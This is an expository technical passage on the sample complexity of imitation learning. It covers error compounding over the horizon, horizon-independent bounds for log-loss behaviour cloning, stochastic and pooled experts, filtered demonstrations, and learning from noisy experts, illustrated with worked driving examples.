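Ross and Bagnell accompanied their bound with a small decision process in which a learner with imitation error ε actually loses an amount of order εH². Ross and colleagues describe an older example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its previous prediction as the input for the next. One wrong prediction makes the following ones wrong too, until a second error cancels the first. With ε = 0.001, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 items and 284 over 1,000, close to the figures for the car that can't return to the road.

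Both examples start from a learner with a given error rate and don't show how many demonstrations it takes to reduce that rate. Behaviour cloning needs only one trajectory to solve Ross and Bagnell's example, and the same can be true of driving. If the whole road is straight and the driver always steers straight, a learner that copies one recording makes no errors.

Ross and Bagnell's example shows that an analysis that uses only ε, and no other information about the learner or the task, can't guarantee a gap of smaller order than εH². Determining whether every learner must incur a loss quadratic in H requires a bound in terms of n.

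For behaviour cloning with a lookup table, an upper bound follows immediately from the count of unseen states. The average imitation error is at most |S|/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the average gap is at most

|S|H² / (en).

With 1,000 states and 100 steps per drive, guaranteeing an average gap of at most 10 points takes about 370,000 recorded drives. With 200 steps, it takes about 1.5 million. If the target is instead a gap of at most 10% of the available reward, the 200-step drive needs only twice as many recordings as the 100-step drive, because the available reward doubles and so does the allowed gap.

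Rajaraman and colleagues then construct a problem on which no learner can do much better. A car that enters the one bad state stays there and earns nothing more. In every other state, the driver's action earns one point and the next state is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, while any other action sends the car to the bad state. The distribution has one common state and |S| − 2 rare ones, each with probability 1/(n + 1), which maximizes a state's contribution to the unseen share. They choose the driver's action at random for each state at each step, so a recording of the action in one state at one step gives no information about the others.

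The driver earns all H points. A learner that meets an unrecorded state has to guess, and with three steering actions it guesses wrong two times out of three. With 1,000 states and 5,000 drives, the unseen share is 7.3%, so the learner makes a fatal mistake at nearly 5% of steps. It loses about 81 of the 100 points on average, and no method can do better. With 500,000 drives, and the rare states correspondingly rarer, the best learner loses 2.4 points on a 100-step drive and 9.5 points on a 200-step drive, so doubling the horizon almost quadruples the loss. The upper bounds on these losses are 7.4 and 29 points.

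Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, summarise why the loss grows with the square of the horizon. By step t, the chance that the learner has already made a mistake is of order |S|t/n, and after a mistake it loses one point of reward at every step. Summing over t gives a loss of order |S|H²/n. They add that knowing that the expert is optimal doesn't help in this setting, but knowing the dynamics does, because the learner can then plan how to recover from a mistake.

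The lower bound also holds for a learner that can query the expert while it drives. A run in which the learner follows the expert's answers is just another demonstration, and if it ever deviates, the car enters the bad state and the learner finds out nothing more in that run. It therefore learns the most by following the expert throughout, and n such runs give it exactly as much information as n recorded drives, so DAgger can't beat behaviour cloning on this problem.

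This doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, because one wrong action at the start of a run loses all H points, so μ = H. Querying the expert can help when μ is small. Foster and colleagues analyse a version of DAgger for policies with a separate table at each step and obtain a gap of order μ|S|H/n, up to logarithmic factors. They credit Rajaraman and colleagues with showing that interaction can reduce the dependence on the horizon from H² to μH for such policies. So for these policies, querying can remove the quadratic dependence when the expert could recover from mistakes, but not when mistakes are permanent.

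The lower bound describes a worst case, and errors in practical tasks can compound less or more severely. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that, in tasks where the learner sees only part of the state, the loss depended strongly on the horizon for behaviour cloning and less so for DAgger, a difference it attributes to recoverability. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence in similar tasks when the policy class contained the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* therefore suggests that a learner's inability to represent the expert may matter more for compounding than a shortage of demonstrations. Errors can also compound faster than quadratically. For continuous control, where actions are real numbers such as steering angles, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites lower bounds that grow exponentially.

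The construction by Rajaraman and colleagues also depends on the driver having an unrelated rule for every step, so a longer drive increases both the number of rules the learner must learn and how much it can lose. Real drivers mostly respond to a bend in the same way each time. For learners that use the same parameters at every step, Foster and colleagues show that the logarithmic loss removes one factor of H.

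## The known horizon and when the quadratic term disappears

Foster and colleagues removed one factor of H by comparing whole runs of the learner with whole runs of the expert, instead of starting from the error per step. Their bound still requires a known horizon, because it covers only the first H steps of a run.

### Fitting the distribution of whole drives

The logarithmic loss scores a policy one action at a time, but minimising it amounts to fitting a distribution over complete drives. If the car follows a policy π, the probability of a particular drive is a product of three parts:

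P(x₁) × [π(a₁|x₁) × … × π(a_H|x_H)] × [P(x₂|x₁, a₁) × … × P(x_H|x_{H−1}, a_{H−1})].

The first part is the probability of the starting state, the second is the probability of the recorded actions under the policy, and the third describes how the car and the road respond. Only the second part depends on the policy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the policy that makes the recorded drives most probable also minimises the total of log(1/π(a|x)) over the recorded actions, which is the logarithmic loss. Behaviour cloning with this loss is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution of whole trajectories. The learner doesn't need to know the dynamics, because they add the same constant to every policy's score.

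The standard guarantees for maximum-likelihood estimation apply to independent samples, which here are whole drives, and give the earlier bound of 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n on the squared Hellinger distance. With a million policies, 1,000 drives and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.034, whether each drive has 100 steps or 10,000.

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that the performance gap is at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance. Together the two results give the bound of 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n. (The 2 inside the logarithm is a little slack in their statement.)

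### The chance of any disagreement in a run

Suppose one policy chooses the actions in a run, and at each step a computer also works out what a second policy would have done. The proof depends on ρ, the probability that the two differ at least once, so a run with one mistake counts the same as a run with many. Foster and colleagues show that ρ is the same whichever policy chooses the actions.

This follows from the probability that the two policies, π and π′, agree at every step. For a particular sequence of states and actions, that probability is the product of the starting state's probability, the probability of each next state, and π(a|x) · π′(a|x) at every step. Swapping π and π′ leaves the product unchanged, so the sum over all possible sequences is symmetric too. Since ρ is one minus that sum, ρ is also symmetric.

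The average error per step has no such symmetry. The learner in the earlier example slips off the road with probability 0.1% at each step and never gets back. Over a 100-step drive, its error rate is 0.1% on the driver's states and 4.9% on its own. The chance of at least one disagreement is 9.5% in both cases, because the errors that follow the learner's first slip all happen in a run that already counts as a disagreement.

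If the policies agree throughout a run, they earn the same reward. Any other run can lose at most R, so the gap is at most Rρ. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, which completes the proof.

The classical argument bounds ρ indirectly, first bounding ε by log(|Π|/δ)/n and then ρ by Hε. Each step is accurate for some wrong policies, but not for the same ones. One policy might disagree with the driver at every step of the 1% of drives that are foggy, and another at a single random step in 1% of drives. Both have ρ = 1%, so each has a 37% chance of going undetected in 100 recordings. The foggy policy has ε = 1%, which makes Hε a hundred times too large. The scattered policy has ε = 0.01%, which makes Hε exactly right, but the classical bound on ε is far too loose because it doesn't account for the 100 steps per drive at which the mistake could be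 caught.

The same reasoning gives a shorter proof for deterministic policies. If a policy is wrong, a random drive reveals this with probability ρ, so the policy-counting argument works with ρ in place of ε, and every policy that fits all the recordings has ρ ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n. For R = 1, a gap of 0.1, a million policies and δ = 0.05, this bound requires 169 drives, compared with 1,401 for the logarithmic-loss theorem and 16,812 for the classical bound. Foster and colleagues conclude that counting disagreements can also avoid the extra factor of H if every policy in Π is deterministic and the learner fits the recordings perfectly.

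They still prefer the logarithmic loss because it is easier to work with, allows stochastic policies and, they argue, tolerates imperfect training better. If training leaves an average disagreement of ε₀ per recorded step, the gap can be of order RHε₀, whereas an excess logarithmic loss of ε₀ adds only about Rε₀. However, they measure the disagreement per step and the excess loss per drive. A network whose logarithmic loss is 0.001 too high at each of 100 steps has an excess of 0.1 per drive, so the factor of H returns and the advantage of the logarithmic loss is smaller than it first appears.

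### Shared and separate parameters

The theorem requires Π to contain the expert and every run to earn a total reward between 0 and R. The bound is then independent of H as long as log|Π| does not grow with H.

The term log|Π| need not grow with the horizon H if the policy class uses parameter sharing, which means using the same learned parameters at every step. The policy can still behave differently at different steps. For example, a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, applies the same weights to generate each word, but its output depends on the preceding text. If each step has its own parameters instead, the learner must choose H policies, one per step, and log|Π| is the sum of H logarithms.

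This table gives Foster and colleagues' upper bounds for deterministic experts, omitting constants. |Π_h| is the number of policies available at a single step.

| | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward (R does not grow with H) | R · log\|Π\| / n | HR · log\|Π_h\| / n |
| Dense reward (R = H) | H · log\|Π\| / n | H² · log\|Π_h\| / n |

Suppose a drive earns one point for arriving, the target gap is 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With a class of a million policies whose parameters are shared across steps, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough for any H. If the policy for each of 100 steps is instead chosen separately from a million options, the whole class contains 10^600 policies and the number of demonstrations that is enough rises to about 111,000.

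Under dense reward, the same numbers of drives guarantee a gap of at most 10 points out of 100. If the length of each drive doubles to 200 steps and the target stays at 10 points, the number of drives needed doubles to 2,801 with shared parameters and quadruples to about 443,000 with separate ones. If the target is instead a tenth of the available reward, the number needed with shared parameters stays at 1,401 for every horizon.

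The quadratic lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues is consistent with this, because their problem belongs in the bottom right cell of the table, where the new bound is also quadratic. Foster and colleagues point out that almost all practical work on imitation learning shares parameters across steps, so the left column applies to most trained systems.

For an infinite policy class, the bound depends on the horizon again, but more weakly. The proof replaces |Π| with a covering number, and the policies in the cover have to be H times closer together because small differences in probability multiply over H steps. For policies built from d weighted features, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance is of order d · log(BHn/δ)/n, where B limits the size of the weights and features. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 adds only 4.6 to the logarithm. For classes that can't be described by a fixed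 number of parameters, the dependence on H can be polynomial, and Foster and colleagues leave the best achievable rate open.

Under dense reward, no method can remove the remaining factor of H for every policy class. Suppose the two earlier policies, which differ only in fog, disagree at every step of a foggy drive, one drive in n is foggy on average, and only correct steps in fog earn a point. If the n recordings contain no fog, which happens about 37% of the time, the learner must guess, and a wrong guess loses all H points on a foggy drive. The learner's expected loss is therefore about 0.18H/n. Knowing the dynamics doesn't reduce it. Even though each wrong action loses only one point and recovery is easy, asking the driver for advice doesn't help either, because the learner can't make fog appear.

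A small change to the example makes interaction valuable again. Suppose the driver never enters a certain tunnel with artificial fog in it. No recording shows what the driver would do there, but a learner that can steer into the tunnel and ask the driver will identify the right policy in one visit. DAgger wouldn't find the tunnel, because none of the policies it tries would enter it. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this form and admit that the construction is somewhat contrived. They call the difference between offline and online learning "not fundamental" in their conference abstract and "smaller than previously thought" in the full paper. The second description fits the theorems better, since querying can still improve the guarantee when each step has separate parameters.

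### Random choices with long consequences

The quadratic dependence can return with shared parameters if the expert is stochastic. For this case Foster and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of order

√(σ² · log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R · log(n) · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The new quantity, σ², measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward. At each step, the expected future reward after the chosen action can differ from its average over the actions the expert might have chosen. σ² is the square of this difference, summed over steps and averaged over runs. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds the variance of the total reward, which is at most R². If R = 1, the bound therefore contains no explicit H, although it shrinks only as 1/√n. Under dense reward, σ can be of order H, and the first term becomes H · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n). Reducing that term to a fixed value then takes on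 the order of H² demonstrations.

A drive with a single traffic island at the start shows why the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the horizon. The drive lasts 100 steps. One side of the island leads to a road that earns a point at every step, and the other leads to a road that earns nothing. The driver picks a side at random with fixed probabilities near one half, and nothing later in the drive depends on steering. Each recording therefore gives only one sample of the driver's choice, however many steps follow. After n recordings, the learner's estimate of the probabilities is typically wrong by 0.5/√n, which changes its expected reward by 50/√n points. Reducing the typical error to one point takes 2,500 recordings. On a 200-step drive, the same error in the probabilities changes the expected reward by twice as much, so one-point accuracy takes 10,000 recordings.

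A learner that knew which side earned points could always choose it and outperform the driver. But the recordings contain no rewards, so leaning to either side is as likely to lose points as to gain them. Foster and colleagues use this fact to prove their lower bound for stochastic experts. They pair two possible drivers with two possible reward functions, and every learner, online or offline, can have a gap of order σ/√n on at least one of the four combinations.

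The construction also allows several choices per drive. If the car passes an island at every step and each choice affects only one point, 100 recorded drives of 100 steps contain 10,000 tosses. A learner that uses the same probability at every island then needs only 25 drives for a typical error of one point. The total reward at stake is still 100 points, but it is spread over many small choices, so their random variation averages out. In general, the number of demonstrations needed grows linearly with H if no single action can raise or lower the expected reward by more than a constant when the expert takes over afterwards.

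The bound for stochastic experts also applies to language models. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the bound does not depend explicitly on the answer's length. Other researchers have observed errors accumulating in generated text. Foster and colleagues suggest that this may come from the difficulty of learning the distribution well, including the choice of architecture, data and optimisation, rather than from next-token prediction itself. Length can still matter indirectly, because a longer text may need a more complicated policy, which is harder to learn.

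### Experiments with longer runs

In experiments from 2024, Foster and colleagues varied the horizon while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. They used a trained neural network as the expert and trained a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to imitate its recorded runs. Because the architectures matched, the policy class contained the expert. They also scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every horizon, which corresponds to the sparse row of the table.

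Two of the tasks stay equally hard however long they last. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure walks to the right by controlling its joints. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies and the network sees only the screen. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the performance gap stayed roughly flat in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. The authors conjecture that longer runs helped because they contain more recorded actions. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out this improvement.

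Walker2d isn't a clean test of the theorem. Its actions are real numbers, and a learner that spreads its probability over a continuous range almost never reproduces a deterministic expert's action exactly, which leaves the Hellinger distance at its maximum. The flat curve is evidence that horizon independence can hold beyond the cases the proof covers. Squared error also performed about as well as the logarithmic loss, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice of loss produced the flat curve.

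In the bracket-matching task, Dyck, the gap rose with the horizon even though the small transformer shared its parameters across steps. A longer sequence can have more brackets open at once, so the policy has to keep track of more. The result fits the theorem because log|Π| no longer stays constant as H grows. Adding steps of the same kind may require no extra demonstrations, but longer tasks are often harder, so the phrase "horizon-independent" has limits.

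### After the last recorded step

All these results compare the first H steps of a run. Foster and colleagues trained a separate imitator for each horizon and tested it at that same horizon, so their flat curves don't show how a walker trained on 50-step recordings would perform over 500 steps.

A learner with separate parameters for each step has no policy for step H + 1, while one with shared parameters can keep driving but is no longer covered by the guarantee. Suppose every recorded drive lasts 100 steps and ends just before a motorway. Two policies in Π may agree everywhere in town and choose opposite actions on the motorway. The learner cannot tell which is right from any number of these recordings, so it may have ρ = 0 over the first 100 steps and still disagree with the driver at step 101 every time.

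An expert may also behave differently because the episode is about to end. If the driver brakes during the last ten steps of each 100-step demonstration, and the learner's inputs include the step number, a perfect copy will start braking at step 91 of a 1,000-step drive.

A long run can be treated as a series of short ones only if each short run starts from the same distribution of states as the expert's recordings. Suppose the learner departs from the driver in 5% of 100-step drives. If the condition holds, the chance of at least one departure over ten consecutive blocks of 100 steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A delivery van that returns to its depot after every round might meet the condition, but a car on a long road doesn't, because its second block starts wherever the first one ended. No recording begins in that state, even if the learner copied the driver perfectly for the first 100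 steps.

Recording at the full length removes the problem. For a class of a million policies with shared parameters and δ = 0.05, 2,801 recordings guarantee a departure rate of at most 5% over whatever length they cover, so if each lasts 1,000 steps, the 5% applies to the whole 1,000-step drive. Short recordings could provide the same assurance for the delivery van, but reducing the rate to 0.5% per block would take about 28,000 of them. Both sets contain about 2.8 million recorded steps, so longer recordings require the same amount of driving but remove the need to assume that every block starts afresh.

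### Runs of different lengths

Many tasks have no fixed length. A drive ends on arrival, which may take 60 steps or 600. The usual way to fit such a task into a fixed-horizon theorem is to choose a maximum length H and add a final state that the car can't leave and where it receives no further reward. A drive that ends after 60 steps spends the remaining steps in that state, where the learner's mistakes can't reduce its total reward because every action has the same effect.

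With shared parameters and a reward of one point for arriving, the padding requires no extra demonstrations, because the bound for a finite class doesn't contain H. Under dense reward, a few long drives can make the guarantee much weaker. If most drives last 100 steps but some last 1,000, then R = 1,000. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points then takes 14,004 recordings instead of 1,401, even if long drives are rare.

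If the driver decides when to end the drive, stopping is one of the actions. A learner that stops too early or too late has disagreed with the driver, and one that misses the stop may continue indefinitely. The proof needs a lower limit on the total reward of such a run. Suppose the learner misses the stop in 1% of drives and then loses one point for each further step. If a time limit ends the run 100 steps later, the average loss is one point. If the limit comes 10,000 steps later, the average loss is 100 points, and with no limit it is unbounded. R therefore has to cover the whole range from the learner's worst possible run to the expert's best run, which usually requires imposing a time limit.

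### Discounting as a horizon

Another approach lets a run continue forever but gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward earned t steps after the start is multiplied by γ^t. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon and describe infinite-horizon models as much more popular in practice than fixed-horizon ones.

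Discounting can also be interpreted as a chance that a run ends at each step. In the setting that Moulin and colleagues study, an episode continues with probability γ after each step. Otherwise it ends, and a new one begins from the original distribution of starting states. With γ = 0.99, an episode lasts 100 steps on average. The chance that an episode lasts beyond t steps is γ^t, so its expected total reward equals the expected discounted reward of an endless run. The restarts also satisfy the condition that the calculation with ten blocks needed, but a real car on a long road doesn't restart at random, even if its reward is discounted.

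In the classical analysis of behaviour cloning, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H directly. A first mistake at step t can lose at most γ^t/(1 − γ) discounted points. If ε is the average disagreement on the driver's states, with later steps weighted less in the same way, adding up these losses gives a gap of at most

ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 this is 10,000ε, the same as εH² for a 100-step drive.

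The whole-run argument removes one of the two factors here as well. Cut each recording after T steps. The discounted reward within those steps is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the fixed-horizon theorem applies with R = 1/(1 − γ), and the driver can earn at most γ^T/(1 − γ) discounted points after the cut. For a deterministic driver in Π, the gap is therefore at most

8 · log(2|Π|/δ) / ((1 − γ)n) + γ^T / (1 − γ).

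With γ = 0.99 and T = 459, the second term is just under one point. For a million policies and δ = 0.05, 1,556 recordings of 459 steps are enough to guarantee a discounted gap of at most 10 points out of 100.

Setting T to the effective horizon of 100 would make the recordings too short. After 100 steps, γ^T is still 0.37, so up to 37 of the 100 discounted points can come from later steps that the recordings don't contain. More recordings reduce only the first term, so with 100-step recordings the guaranteed gap cannot fall below 37 points.

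## Independent demonstrations from one error-free expert

The bounds so far assume that each recorded drive is an independent run by the same driver, and that the driver's recorded actions are the ones to copy. The first assumption is called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Real collections of demonstrations often break these assumptions. For example, a robotics company might hire 20 operators, delete their failed attempts and accept that they sometimes press the wrong button.

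### A thousand drives from twenty people

The policy-counting proof multiplies together the probabilities that each drive fails to expose a wrong policy. This requires the drives to be independent of one another, but the steps within a drive can be dependent.

Suppose a team records 50 drives from each of 20 people, all of whom follow exactly the same rule. Each person drives only in their own neighbourhood, and 5% of neighbourhoods have tram tracks. If the 20 neighbourhoods are a random sample, there is a 36% chance that none of them has tram tracks, in which case the 1,000 recordings contain no information about how to drive on tracks. A thousand drives in a thousand randomly chosen neighbourhoods would miss tram tracks with probability below 10⁻²².

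Keeping only one drive from each person recovers a valid guarantee. Those 20 drives are independent, so the logarithmic-loss theorem applies with n = 20. For a million policies, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, it bounds the gap at 700 points, which is useless because a run can earn at most 100. With 1,000 independent drives, the bound would be 14 points. The other 49 drives per person carry some information, so the full dataset is worth somewhere between 20 and 1,000 independent drives.

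Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, called the design effect. If each of several people contributes m measurements, and two measurements from the same person have correlation r, then N measurements are worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula describes the accuracy of an average, such as mean speed. It is not a theorem about imitation, but it illustrates how much clustering can matter.

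| Recordings | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 50 drives each | 1,000 | 290 | 93 | 20 |
| 20 people, 500 drives each | 10,000 | 385 | 99 | 20 |
| 200 people, 5 drives each | 1,000 | 833 | 556 | 200 |

With a correlation of 0.2, recording ten times as many drives from the same people adds the equivalent of six independent drives, whereas spreading the original 1,000 drives over ten times as many people adds the equivalent of more than 450.

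*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found a similar pattern in robot experiments, with rooms and objects in place of people. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, trained robots to pour water and to place a computer mouse on its mat, and tested them in new rooms with new objects. Performance stopped improving at about 400 demonstrations with 8 combinations of room and object, 800 with 16, and 1,600 with 32, which is about 50 demonstrations per combination each time. In another test with 16 rooms and 64 objects, more than 6,400 demonstrations did little better than 800. The design-effect formula levels off in the same way. At r = 0.2, 50 recordings per group give 93% of the effective sample that unlimited recordings from those groups would. The experiments didn't measure r, so they support the general pattern but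 not that particular value.

Clustering is harmless if the learner will only ever drive in the 20 recorded neighbourhoods. The team then has a complete list of neighbourhoods instead of a small sample of them, and 50 independent drives from each. These drives are independent but not identically distributed, since a wrong policy may have a different chance ρᵢ of disagreeing in each one. The policy-counting proof still works, because the chance that the policy survives every drive is

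(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂) … (1 − ρₙ) ≤ e^(−(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ)).

The right-hand side depends only on the average of the ρᵢ, so the usual bound of log(|Π|/δ)/n holds for the average chance of disagreement across the conditions the team recorded. Demonstrations from a deterministic expert therefore need not be identically distributed, but the guarantee covers only the mixture of those conditions.

### Several experts and one learner

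That argument requires every driver to follow the same rule. If the drivers differ, pooling their recordings produces a stochastic expert, even if each driver is consistent. Suppose half of them always take the motorway and average 90 points, while the other half always go through town and average 70. Without names on the recordings, the data look like they came from one driver who picks a route at random and averages 80.

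A policy that chooses each action as often as the pool of drivers did in that state at that step earns exactly the drivers' average reward, so blending the drivers does not in itself lose reward. The policy chooses first actions in the same proportions as the pool, so it reaches each second state as often as the pool did, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. This holds only if the state includes everything that links a driver's choices over time. If the state leaves something out, the learner is missing information, which affects whether it can represent the expert at all.

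Pooling does require more data. As with the traffic island, the observed share of motorway drivers is typically off by 0.5/√n after n recordings. The routes differ by 20 points, so the learner's expected reward is typically off by 10/√n, which is one point after 100 recordings and a tenth of a point after 10,000. Without pooling, the bound for each driver would have shrunk as 1/n.

In Foster and colleagues' theorem for stochastic experts, the slow 1/√n term is proportional to σ, which measures how much the expert's random choices affect later reward. In this example, σ is 10 points. If both routes averaged 80 points, σ would be zero, and the bound would again shrink as 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Pooling drivers with different habits therefore requires far fewer demonstrations when the habits are equally good.

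Putting the driver's name in the state restores a deterministic expert, because each driver always acts the same way in a given situation. Each policy in the class must then include a rule for every driver. With 20 drivers, and a million options for each driver's rule chosen separately, log|Π| is 20 times larger, and guaranteeing an average gap of 10 points takes 22,400 drives instead of 1,401. If the drivers shared most of their habits, a smaller class and fewer drives would be enough. The guarantee is also an average over drivers, so the learner may still copy a rarely recorded driver badly.

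One person can create the same problem by improving during the recording. If a driver averages 70 points in the first 500 drives and 90 in the last 500, a perfect copy of the whole dataset averages 80. Keeping only the last 500 gives a single expert who averages 90, but the bound on the gap is then 28 points, twice the 14 for a thousand consistent drives. If the driver changes technique because of a near miss in an earlier drive, the drives also aren't independent.

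### Deleting the failures

Keeping only successful runs changes what a stochastic expert appears to do. Suppose a driver tries to overtake a slow lorry in half of all drives. Overtaking succeeds half the time and waiting always succeeds, so the driver arrives in 75% of drives. Only a third of the successful drives include overtaking, so a learner trained on them overtakes a third of the time and arrives in 83% of drives.

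Deleting failures has made this learner better than the driver, but it still falls well short of the 100% success rate in its training data. Some of the recorded successes depended on a gap in the traffic. The learner can copy the decision to overtake, but it can't control whether there is a gap.

Keeping only successful drives leaves a deterministic driver's recorded actions correct but makes difficult situations look rarer than they are. If 2% of drives meet black ice and the driver gets through a quarter of those, ice appears in only about 0.5% of the successful drives. A learner that always does the wrong thing on ice would disagree with the driver in 2% of real drives, about four times as often as in the recordings.

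How much this matters depends on the reward. If the reward depends only on arriving, the learner cannot do worse than the driver on drives where the driver would have failed, so the guarantee needs only the successful drives. If the reward also depends on how bad a crash is, the deleted drives may have been the only record of how the driver limits the damage.

### Number, variety and consistency

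With a fixed recording budget, collecting more examples of the same thing leaves room for fewer examples of different things. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, tested this tradeoff with a robot control model and a dataset of over a million recordings from a single type of robot. They built three training sets, each a tenth of the whole. The first came from a random tenth of the settings, such as a kitchen counter or a dining table. The second contained the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the final tests, and the third contained a random tenth of the recordings from every task. After training a model on each set, they trained all three models on the same recordings of four test tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich.

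On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.33 with few settings, 0.36 with the relevant tasks and 0.46 with the most varied data. The varied set produced the highest score even though a smaller share of its recordings involved skills that the tests required (59% compared with 71%). Increasing the number of varied recordings from 100,000 to a million raised the score from 0.47 to 0.58. Increasing variety at a fixed size therefore raised the score about as much as using ten times as many recordings.

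These scores suggest that the number of recordings describes a dataset poorly when the recordings overlap heavily. They don't test the sample-complexity theorems directly, because the models trained in two stages, the tests included unfamiliar objects and distractions, and the scale measures distance from a perfect score rather than from the demonstrators' performance.

Differences between demonstrators had the opposite effect. Human operators moved the robot along similar paths at different speeds, so nearly identical camera images were paired with different recorded movements. Shi and colleagues trained a second network to predict the typical speed in each situation, then stretched or compressed the recordings to match. They let the speed vary within a task because inserting a plug or pouring water requires slow phases. Correcting the speeds in both training stages raised the average score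 from 0.46 to 0.53, matching the uncorrected model trained on 2.5 times as much first-stage data.

This fits the idea that pooling demonstrations from inconsistent experts wastes data. But the experiment used edited recordings and did not vary the number of operators, so it can't separate the effect of differences between operators from that of each operator's own inconsistency.

Another comparison was between two models whose training datasets differed in consistency. One was trained on 2.4 million recordings from 22 types of robot, and the other on about a million carefully checked recordings from one type. After 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks on a robot new to the second model, the first scored 0.38 and the second 0.43. The difference is no larger than its statistical uncertainty, and the datasets also differed in other ways. Still, the second model was not at an obvious disadvantage,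 even though its dataset was less than half the size.

### When the expert sometimes slips

Consistent experts can still make mistakes. The earlier guarantees treat these mistakes as part of the policy to copy, so a perfect learner would make them just as often. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder problem of learning from an expert who makes mistakes and performing as well as that expert would without them.

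In this model, the learner tries to recover a clean expert's policy from recordings of a noisy expert. At each step, the noisy expert takes the clean expert's action with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. The car carries out the noisy action, so one slip can change the rest of the drive. The main theorem assumes the learner knows both η and the noise distribution. The learner adds the same noise to every policy in Π and picks the policy whose noisy version makes the recordings most probable.

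If Π contains the clean expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ the distance between the learner's drives and the clean expert's satisfies

(Hellinger distance)² ≤ C · (1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^(−(H+2)) · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where C is an unspecified constant. The number κ limits how much more often the noise picks an action than the policies themselves do, counting only actions that those policies might take. It can be set to 1 when the policies are deterministic. Without such a limit, Sriraman and colleagues prove a weaker bound that is still exponential in H and shrinks only as 1/√n.

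For a 100-step drive, (1 − η)^(−H) is about 2.7 when the driver slips at 1% of steps and about 169 at 5%. With the exact exponent and κ = 1, the whole factor is 2.8 at 1% and 197 at 5%. This factor multiplies the amount of data required, so a 5% slip rate can raise the requirement from 1,000 drives to about 200,000. For a 200-step drive, the factor at 5% is about 33,000.

The exponential comes from the number of recordings that reach the end of the drive without a slip. At a 5% slip rate, only about 0.6% of 100-step drives have no slips. If a slip takes the car off the road for good, these are the only recordings that show what the clean expert does near the end. A majority vote among the recorded actions can correct the occasional bad label in a common state, but it can't supply actions for states that hardly any recording reaches.

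Sriraman and colleagues construct worst-case problems where no offline method can avoid exponential growth, even if the learner knows the noise exactly and the clean expert is deterministic. But if the driver can get back on the road within a step or two, most recordings still contain useful examples from late in the drive. Noise can even help. DART, for example, deliberately disturbs the expert so that the demonstrations include recoveries.

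The exponential factor also disappears if the learner only has to match the noisy driver, because the ordinary theorem for stochastic experts then applies. But a driver who slips at 5% of steps slips at least once in 99.4% of 100-step drives, so matching that driver is a very poor standard on a road where slips are permanent.

### Asking the noisy expert

Online learning avoids the exponential because the expert's slips no longer affect the car's path. The learner drives, and at each step the noisy expert suggests an action that the learner records but doesn't carry out. A bad suggestion corrupts one label without affecting the rest of the drive. Every run then yields labels for its late states, not only the 0.6% without a slip.

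The analysis compares the noisy expert's suggestions with the noisy version of the learner's policy, in the states the learner reaches. Converting the distance between these into a distance from the clean expert introduces a factor of (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)², up to a constant. This factor doesn't depend on the length of the drive. With η = 0.05 and κ = 1 it is 1.16, compared with 197 offline.

The learner still has to find a policy that makes the first distance small. Sriraman and colleagues propose an algorithm called NAIL, which starts with equal weight on every policy in Π and raises the weights of those that best predict the noisy suggestions. For an arbitrary expert and a target ε for the squared Hellinger distance, it needs on the order of

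H² · log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

rounds of driving. This grows much more slowly with H than the offline requirement does, but it isn't smaller for every task. At a 5% slip rate and 100 steps, ignoring constants, the factor in front of log|Π|/ε² is about 11,000 for NAIL and 3,500 for the general offline bound. At 200 steps it is about 44,000 for NAIL and 600,000 offline.

Deterministic experts allow a better result, even if the learner doesn't know the noise, provided the clean action is the most common suggestion in every state. If the expert slips at up to 40% of steps, the clean action is still the most common, even when every slip goes to the same wrong action. At 60% it might not be, and the learner couldn't then tell the expert's policy from the noise. When the clean action leads by a clear margin in every state, a variant of NAIL needs a number of rounds proportional to log|Π|/ε, with no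 dependence on H.

Sriraman and colleagues applied these ideas to language models in experiments. The standard online method for language models is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model gives feedback on each token. They trained their version of NAIL by gradient descent, so the experiments test NAIL's way of collecting feedback, not the exact algorithm in the proof.

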